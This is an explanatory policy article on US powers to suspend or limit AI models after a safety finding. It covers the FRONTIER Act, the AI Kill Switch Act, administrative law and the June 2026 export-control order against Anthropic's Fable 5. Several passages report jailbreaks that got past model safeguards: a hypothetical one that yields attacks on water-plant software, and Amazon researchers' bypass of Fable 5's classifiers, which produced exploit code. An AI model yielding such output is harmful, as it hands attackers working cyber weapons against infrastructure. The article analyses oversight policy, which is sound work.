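# Executive powers to suspend or limit AI models after a safety finding

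## What the power is and where the law stands

A power to suspend or limit an AI model gives a government official legal authority to order a developer to withdraw a model, delay its release, or restrict who may use it and for what. Regulators in older fields have held comparable powers for decades; an aviation regulator, for example, can ground an aircraft type after a crash. The United States has no federal statute creating such a power for AI, though members of Congress have proposed several. The gap matters most when an audit concludes that a model is dangerous and the model is already public, or will be within weeks. The developer then decides by default whether people keep their access while it and the auditor argue.

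Suppose a company releases a model in March, and by May several million people use it, mostly to write software. An outside auditor then reports a jailbreak, a set of prompts that gets past the model's safeguards and makes it write working attacks on the software that controls water-treatment plants. The company answers that a fix is nearly ready and that few people have the skill to use the attacks. An official must decide whether to wait for the fix and risk a contaminated water supply, or order the model offline and risk cutting off millions of people because of an audit that turns out to be wrong.

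### The basic terms

The company's product is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters tend to use computing power as a stand-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill still in committee, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer.

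Deployment means making a model available to people outside the developer. The bill's definition excludes access given mainly to let an outsider help build or evaluate the model, so the auditor could have tested the water-plant model in January without the test counting as deployment. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, for instance to write its code. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An official with power over deployment alone could not have restricted that model. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wrote its emergency power to cover development and internal use as well.

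The auditor's report is a safety finding, which is a conclusion by an auditor, an agency, an outside researcher or the developer itself that a model poses a stated danger. A safety finding is not binding on its own. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, but even an IVO could not take a model off the market. Doing so requires a restriction order, which is any binding government order that suspends a model or limits who may use it, how, or for what.

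Most of the US proposals reserve such orders for very large harms. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Poisoning a large city's water would meet that threshold, but shutting down a village plant for an afternoon probably would not.

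### Four kinds of power

Legislators can give officials this authority in four forms, which differ mainly in who has to make the first move.

Where the law requires approval before release, the developer must satisfy an official before putting a model on the market. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes close to requiring this. Developers above a set computing threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before offering them to the public, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government testers might have found the water-plant jailbreak in February, before anyone relied on the model. They might also have missed it, since a few weeks of testing cannot match what millions of users will try. Testing would also have delayed the release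 of every harmless model.

Under a power to suspend models after release, a company can release a model without approval, and an official must act to stop it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users or shut it down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order those steps after a serious incident. This approach doesn't delay harmless models. But by May people have built the water-plant model into their work, so withdrawing it is far more disruptive than refusing it in February would have been. And no order can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, once copies are in circulation.

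Conditions on use are narrower. An official could leave the model online for most purposes but require the company to block requests about industrial control software, or to accept them only from vetted security researchers. Drafters often include this in the power to suspend. A restriction under the FRONTIER Act could apply to particular categories of people, purposes or channels of access, and it could depend on whether the developer has put specified safeguards in place. That would suit the water-plant case, because the order could end automatically once the fix works.

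The remaining form is a court injunction, which the official must persuade a judge to grant. Both House bills include a version. The FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General sue for an injunction making a developer comply with its independent-verification duties, and the Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary refer actual or expected violations to the Attorney General for a civil suit. Having a judge decide first protects against a careless or vindictive official, but both provisions depend on a breach of the statute. The company in the example may have hired its auditor, filed its reports and broken no rule, in which case the judge would have nothing to enforce even though the model is dangerous.

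### The administrative law behind an order

An official who issues a restriction order without going to court first will usually have to defend it in court afterwards. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default rules for that review, though Congress can change them in a particular statute. Five ideas from this body of law come up repeatedly.

A written finding is the official's own statement of the facts and the reasons for acting. It is separate from the auditor's safety finding but may rely on it. In the water-plant case, it would explain what the auditor did, whether government testers could reproduce the attacks, and why the company's promised fix is inadequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order before completing the written finding, but a final order would require the full finding.

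The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would bear it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If nobody could establish whether the attacks would work on a real plant, the order would not stand. If the company bore the burden instead, it would have to show that its model is safe, which is hard to do for a system that millions of people can prompt in any way they like.

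Courts generally review only final agency action, meaning a decision that completes the agency's process and has legal consequences. An order to take the model offline normally qualifies, but a letter telling the company that the department is studying the audit does not. If an official instead phones the company and presses it to withdraw the model "voluntarily", a judge may have nothing to review, which is one argument for having a formal power. It is less clear whether a provisional order qualifies, but Congress can remove the doubt by providing for judicial review in the statute.

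If a judge does review the order, the usual test is whether it was "arbitrary and capricious". The judge checks whether the official considered the relevant evidence and gave an explanation that fits it, but does not rerun the tests or ask what he or she would have done in the official's place. The order would probably be upheld if the Secretary weighed the company's test results and found them unconvincing, but probably not if the Secretary never read them. Because the judge works mainly from the record the agency had before it, an order that was right on the facts can be struck down if the written finding is too thin.

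A stay is a decision that an order has no effect while somebody challenges it. For a product that changes as quickly as an AI model, the stay may matter more than the eventual judgment. If the company gets a stay automatically by appealing, the jailbroken model remains online for the length of the case. Without a stay, the company may lose months of business to an order that a court later throws out. The AI Kill Switch Act accepts the second risk at the early stage, because a company could petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition "does not stay" the order.

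### The agencies

The Commerce Department houses two of the relevant offices. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which determine what goods, software and technology may go abroad and to whom. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The Department of Homeland Security handles domestic security, from borders to disaster response. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps government bodies and operators of power grids, water plants and similar systems defend against cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware, Homeland Security would update the Kill Switch Act's coverage through CISA. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks.

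CAISI's staff could try to reproduce the water-plant attacks and CISA's could say how exposed the plants are, but neither office has a power designed for ordering the model offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department resorted to export controls to take down Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, calls this an awkward use of an export law. Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, sets up only voluntary review of leading models, California Insider reported. The accord President Trump signed in September with the heads of the largest AI companies is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Several European and Asian governments already have binding powers.

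### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

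Instead, the sponsors may no longer agree on the bill. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state AI laws stand, whereas the July text would have barred states from adding new obligations on developers in the same areas. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The other changes it lists concern incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build new models. None concerns the Secretary's emergency power, so the July text is still the one to read on that subject.

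The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) dates from the same day. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In late November it was still with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. He has more leverage than most sponsors because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

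Three senators are still negotiating a third proposal, which they have not yet introduced. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft circulated in September included a power to block unsafe models. The talks had stalled by the end of that month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session. In November he spoke of common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select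 committee on AI*.

Anthropic has also written a draft bill of its own. A company's draft has no legislative status until a member of Congress introduces it.

As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January, including the two House bills, will die, and its sponsors will have to start over. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the committee that now has the FRONTIER Act, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to help write bills, but AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers have no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law.

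A suspension power would also be hard to pass. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so with 56 Democrats, a suspension power would need at least four Republican senators. It would also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, which would take many more Republicans. Trump will have that veto until January 2029 and has said repeatedly that AI needs little regulation.

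## What officials do without a dedicated power: the Fable 5 order and voluntary review

Until Congress passes a statute, an official who wants to stop an AI model can either persuade the developer or look for an existing law that seems to apply. The Trump administration tried both in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took them offline worldwide.

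### The executive order of 2 June

Some AI companies had agreed to voluntary testing before the new order. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it had older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a more formal system aimed only at cyberattacks. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design it.

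Part of the system is a classified benchmarking process that tests a model's cyber capabilities. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the tests are secret, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, as it can with the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, adds that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. The definition is also based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen would fall outside it unless the model was also good at hacking.

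The other part is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", meaning outside organisations that get the model early, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to these partners, although some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, count them back from public release. If the partners then had the model for a month before the public did, officials could have had it for two.

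Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. But two later provisions limit how much a developer can rely on this. One preserves the powers Congress has given to departments, including Commerce's power over exports, and the other provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Lutnick could therefore restrict a model ten days later without contradicting the order, and Anthropic could not have sued him under it.

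### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with much heavier safeguards than Mythos 5, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

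Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that by then US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff had tested the model for weeks, for thousands of hours in total. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. If so, the approval gave Anthropic no legal protection, because no law provided for such approval.

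Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government received their report, and officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about the next few hours. In the administration's account, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate (quoted by the Atlantic Council, a think tank). A source familiar with Anthropic told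 Fortune that nobody had warned the company of a national security threat before the order, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The same article says that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Anthropic evidently knew that officials were worried about the jailbreak, but it may not have known that they were about to issue an order.

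Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. The letter required a Commerce Department licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". It referred to a risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models but gave no supporting facts. Bloomberg's journalists, who saw a copy, wrote that Lutnick "gave no basis" for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

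The ban allowed Americans to keep using both models but covered foreign nationals, whom the export rules define as people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, wherever they are. That included a user in Seoul, many visa holders at universities in Ohio, and some of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer in that position can either risk a violation every time an unknown person types a prompt or cut everyone off. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening.

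Peter Swire, a scholar of law and cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes the same case and quotes an official who told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences. The concern seems to have been more about the model than about foreigners. If so, the same kind of order will work less well next time. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship, according to the legal publisher Mondaq (2026). A developer that can check citizenship could obey an identical order by cutting off only foreigners, and an American criminal with a working jailbreak would keep access.

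### The dispute over the danger

Officials described the jailbreak as serious. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The administration has not published the Amazon report or any tests of its own, so outsiders can't check that description.

Anthropic replied that other models could do the same things. It reran the Amazon report's tasks on several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that they found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still do what the report described by using other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

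By the Monday after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and researchers had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised it. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", which shows that a flaw is real and how someone might use it. Defenders need these to fix flaws. He said only the Mythos models could turn them into complete automated attacks, and only vetted organisations had those models. The signatories also argued that the order hurt defenders most, because it took the best tools from people racing to patch software before attackers found the holes. The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although the jailbreak concerned only Fable 5's safeguards.

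Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product. On 12 June it mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and it did not mention the code demonstrating an exploit until its 30 June account. But it named the models it had tested, including several competitors' products, so anyone with the Amazon report could try to disprove its claims. The government had the report and has published nothing that disproves them.

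A better argument for the order than the one Sacks made is that a hole in Fable 5's safeguards might expose dangerous abilities, even if the first things to get through were harmless. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, and Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably innocent, which leaves a margin around the dangerous ones, and the company answers that the Amazon technique got into this margin and no further. It also says nobody has found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

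So the dispute is over whether a narrow breach makes a wide one likely soon. An official with a few hours to decide on a Friday couldn't have known, and some alarm was reasonable. An eighteen-day shutdown is harder to defend on the public evidence. The testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, and the specific flaw could be fixed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. An order to block the reported technique within a week would have dealt with the same flaw without a worldwide shutdown.

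### The way back online

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June and kept negotiating almost daily. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office released as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Lutnick's letter had largely left out this information. Two of the four members were Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who five weeks later introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

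On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The more dangerous of the two models came back first, which makes sense if the danger lies in who has access, since officials could vet a short list of companies that defend critical infrastructure but not every member of the public who used Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" and to alter the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

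He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council, he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes earlier government access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research.

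Most of this seems useful, and some of it continues work Anthropic was already doing, but little of it concerns the flaw that Amazon found. A statute would normally specify what an official may demand in return for lifting an order. Here Lutnick could ask for whatever Anthropic would accept while its best products were offline, and the two sides settled the terms in private. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer would find it hard to turn that into a standard it could meet.

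### Why export controls fit a hosted model badly

Under the export rules, a company must get a licence from BIS before it sends a controlled item to a restricted country or buyer, or for a restricted use. The rules also cover some transfers inside the United States. If an American firm gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its Texas office, the transfer counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

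BIS usually publishes what it controls. When it wants to move faster, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The letters are confidential, and the public learned of the Fable 5 order because Anthropic announced it.

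Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks there was some factual support for such a risk, given what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities, but it found no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person worldwide.

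A more basic difficulty is that users of a hosted model don't receive the model itself. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and only the text of the answer crosses the border. So the government has to explain what Anthropic has exported, and Rozenshtein considers three possible answers.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, are the best fit, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

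The government could instead treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. That reading would cover a dangerous answer sent to a foreign user. It wouldn't easily justify a ban on all answers, most of which concern ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets and homework, unless the safeguards were so weak that nobody could separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

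In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, evidently because it thought Commerce did not already have that power.

The department's best reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a very large number of questions. If a Chinese laboratory can copy much of Fable 5's ability this way, giving the laboratory access starts to resemble giving it the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that a skilled engineer can often work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. If laborious copying doesn't make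 a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot one.

The essay also points to an exception for widely distributed software. According to the essay, Anthropic had a plausible claim to that exception, and the developer of an open-weight model would probably have a stronger one. If so, export controls work better on models that companies keep on their own servers, where they can fix or withdraw them, than on models that nobody can recall.

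### How far the order was safe from the courts

Congress has made export-control orders unusually hard to challenge, so even an order based on a weak legal theory can stand if nobody gets to test it. The provision at 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts the department's functions under this part of the Export Control Reform Act from two blocks of the Administrative Procedure Act. As a result, the default rules of the Administrative Procedure Act mostly don't apply to these orders.

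The first block, sections 551 and 553 to 559 of title 5, contains the procedural duties, such as giving public notice of a rule and taking comments on it. The second, sections 701 to 706, contains the ordinary right to judicial review, including the "arbitrary and capricious" test and a court's power to grant a stay. Congress listed two exceptions, both concerning penalties for violations. A company could therefore get a formal hearing before it paid a civil penalty, but it would have to disobey the order first and risk prosecution.

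If the Secretary had used this power in the water-plant case, the company could not have gone to court under the Act to argue that he never read its test results or that his letter gave no reasons. Anthropic's supporters made those complaints about the Fable 5 order.

Despite section 4821, judges will generally still hear a claim that an official has violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave him, though claims of the second kind seldom succeed. The exemption therefore protects the Secretary's judgment about how dangerous a model is much better than his reading of the word "export", which most legal commentators doubted. The four House members also asked whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the export law provides for before the government identifies an emerging technology to control. A company might try to raise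 that as well, although a judge could regard it as the sort of procedural complaint that section 4821 was meant to exclude.

One customer sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5, and on 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. No judge has therefore ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export, and the department can make the same claim again.

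### GPT-5.6, the unpublished framework and the accord

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House. Neither office is a regulator, and nobody has cited a law that would have let them force OpenAI to comply.

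OpenAI agreed, and two days later it released the model to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. It called the limited release a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process. According to Axios, it also said the government's reviews were not sustainable. The request seems to have had much the same effect as an order, but OpenAI would have had little to challenge in court.

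The repeatable process, a voluntary framework, was ready at the start of August, but the White House did not publish it. Many people in Washington had expected to read it, because Executive Order 14409 classified only the benchmarking process and not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official who said that being unclassified didn't mean the White House would broadcast it "to everyone". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Fortune, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Smaller developers and the public still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

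Keeping the tests secret is easy to justify, because a published list of hacking benchmarks could tell attackers what to aim for and let developers train their models to pass or fail. It is much harder to justify keeping developers from knowing how long a review lasts or how to dispute its result. The secrecy also favours the companies that were shown the framework. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The document was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including whether a developer in the programme may share its models with foreign governments.

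At the end of September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

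The accord could produce many more safety findings because it commits the largest developers to outside audits, but it does little about what happens after a finding. The government appoints no auditor and sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the auditor reports to the company's board. If the auditor found that a model could write attacks on water plants, the board's promise under the accord would be to make sure the company fixed the problem. The commitments are "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

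### Licensing or voluntary review

The administration maintains that it does not license AI models. Besides the disclaimer in the executive order, the White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight, because "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Critics reply that it has built a licensing system without calling it one. Transformer wrote within days of the Fable 5 order that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model, and Conner's title uses the phrase "de facto".

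The administration has the stronger legal argument, because a developer that declines the review commits no offence and can release a model without waiting for an answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a possible weakness, since the system will have gaps if major developers stay out. A real licensing system would have settled the Fable 5 case before 9 June.

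But developers also have to consider what officials might do if they refuse. A Mondaq article puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the review, because it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Anthropic had cooperated before its launch. According to officials, it then declined to withdraw a model on a Friday afternoon, and that evening it lost its two best products. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI let the government approve its customers. The Fable 5 order very likely influenced that decision, though Altman may also have had other reasons to agree, such as goodwill or concern about the model.

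Officials have kept open the threat of new restrictions. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick claimed a right to tighten the restrictions again if circumstances changed. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for Anthropic's models, but he didn't concede that the department had lacked the power to impose it. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* cites a report in The Information that officials had also been considering a broader system of control over AI models based on export law. But Rozenshtein noted reports in June that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. That made the threat less general but also less predictable. It also fed suspicions about the motive, because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate blacklisting.

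"Licensing" is therefore a fair description of the pressure on the largest developers, but the present arrangement gives developers none of the protections of an ordinary licence. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, gets a decision with reasons, and can appeal a refusal. Once the licence is granted, the authority needs grounds to revoke it. Reuters' source said the government approved Fable 5 before its launch; if so, the approval lasted three days.

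The arrangement is also unreliable for people worried mainly about dangerous models. Officials got their way in June because Anthropic obeyed an order it might have beaten in court and OpenAI agreed to a request it could have refused. A developer with less to lose, or one that had already published its weights, might not comply. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has only blunt tools, emergency export controls and closed-door pressure, and needs proportionate remedies. Anthropic also wants a statute, and said in its statement announcing the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

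## Choosing who decides

A statute has to name the person who signs the order. In the water-plant case, that person would have a few days, or perhaps a few hours, to read a technical report and decide whether to cut off several million users. Ideally the signer would understand the report, gain nothing from either decision, and risk losing the job over a bad one. No existing office meets all three conditions, so every proposal falls short on at least one.

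### A cabinet secretary

Both House bills give the decision to a cabinet secretary. In the FRONTIER Act it is the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the Fable 5 order. The bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the safety rules, license the IVOs and receive their reports. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before finding that a model is dangerous, but does not need the Under Secretary's "concurrence". For example, if the Under Secretary's staff tested the water-plant attacks, the Secretary could take the model offline even if the attacks failed, or leave it online even if they worked.

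The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary. The President appoints Commerce's other under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. The bill covers this appointment in one line of its definitions, which requires no confirmation or qualifications. An adviser who owes the job to the Secretary may find it hard to tell the Secretary that an order would be a mistake.

The best argument for letting a secretary decide is speed, since one person can sign a letter on a Friday afternoon, as Lutnick did. A secretary is also politically answerable, since the President can dismiss one and Congress can summon one to explain, but this accountability mostly comes after the decision. On 4 August 2026, about a month after Fable 5 came back online, a group of senators wrote in a letter that the administration's recent actions had raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic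 effect" (Senator Warner's office, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would involve Congress sooner by requiring the Secretary to send four committees a copy of any emergency order within three days.

The main weakness of giving this power to the Secretary of Commerce is the secretary's lack of independence. The President can fire the secretary at any time, and part of the Commerce Department's job is to promote American industry. A president who thinks AI needs little regulation can appoint a secretary who will never use the power. A president can also appoint someone willing to use it against a company the president has a grudge against.

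The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must act through the director of CISA and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. This suits the water-plant case fairly well, because CISA already works with the plants. But CISA knows less about AI models than CAISI does, and it would have no special expertise if the jailbreak helped somebody make a pathogen instead. Homeland Security doesn't promote the AI industry, so it has less reason to be lenient with a developer. It may also have too little reason to worry about the harm a shutdown would do to everyone else.

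The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. Homeland Security could argue that its orders respond to an incident that has already happened, not to a risk, but a developer would still have a reasonable argument that the orders were unenforceable.

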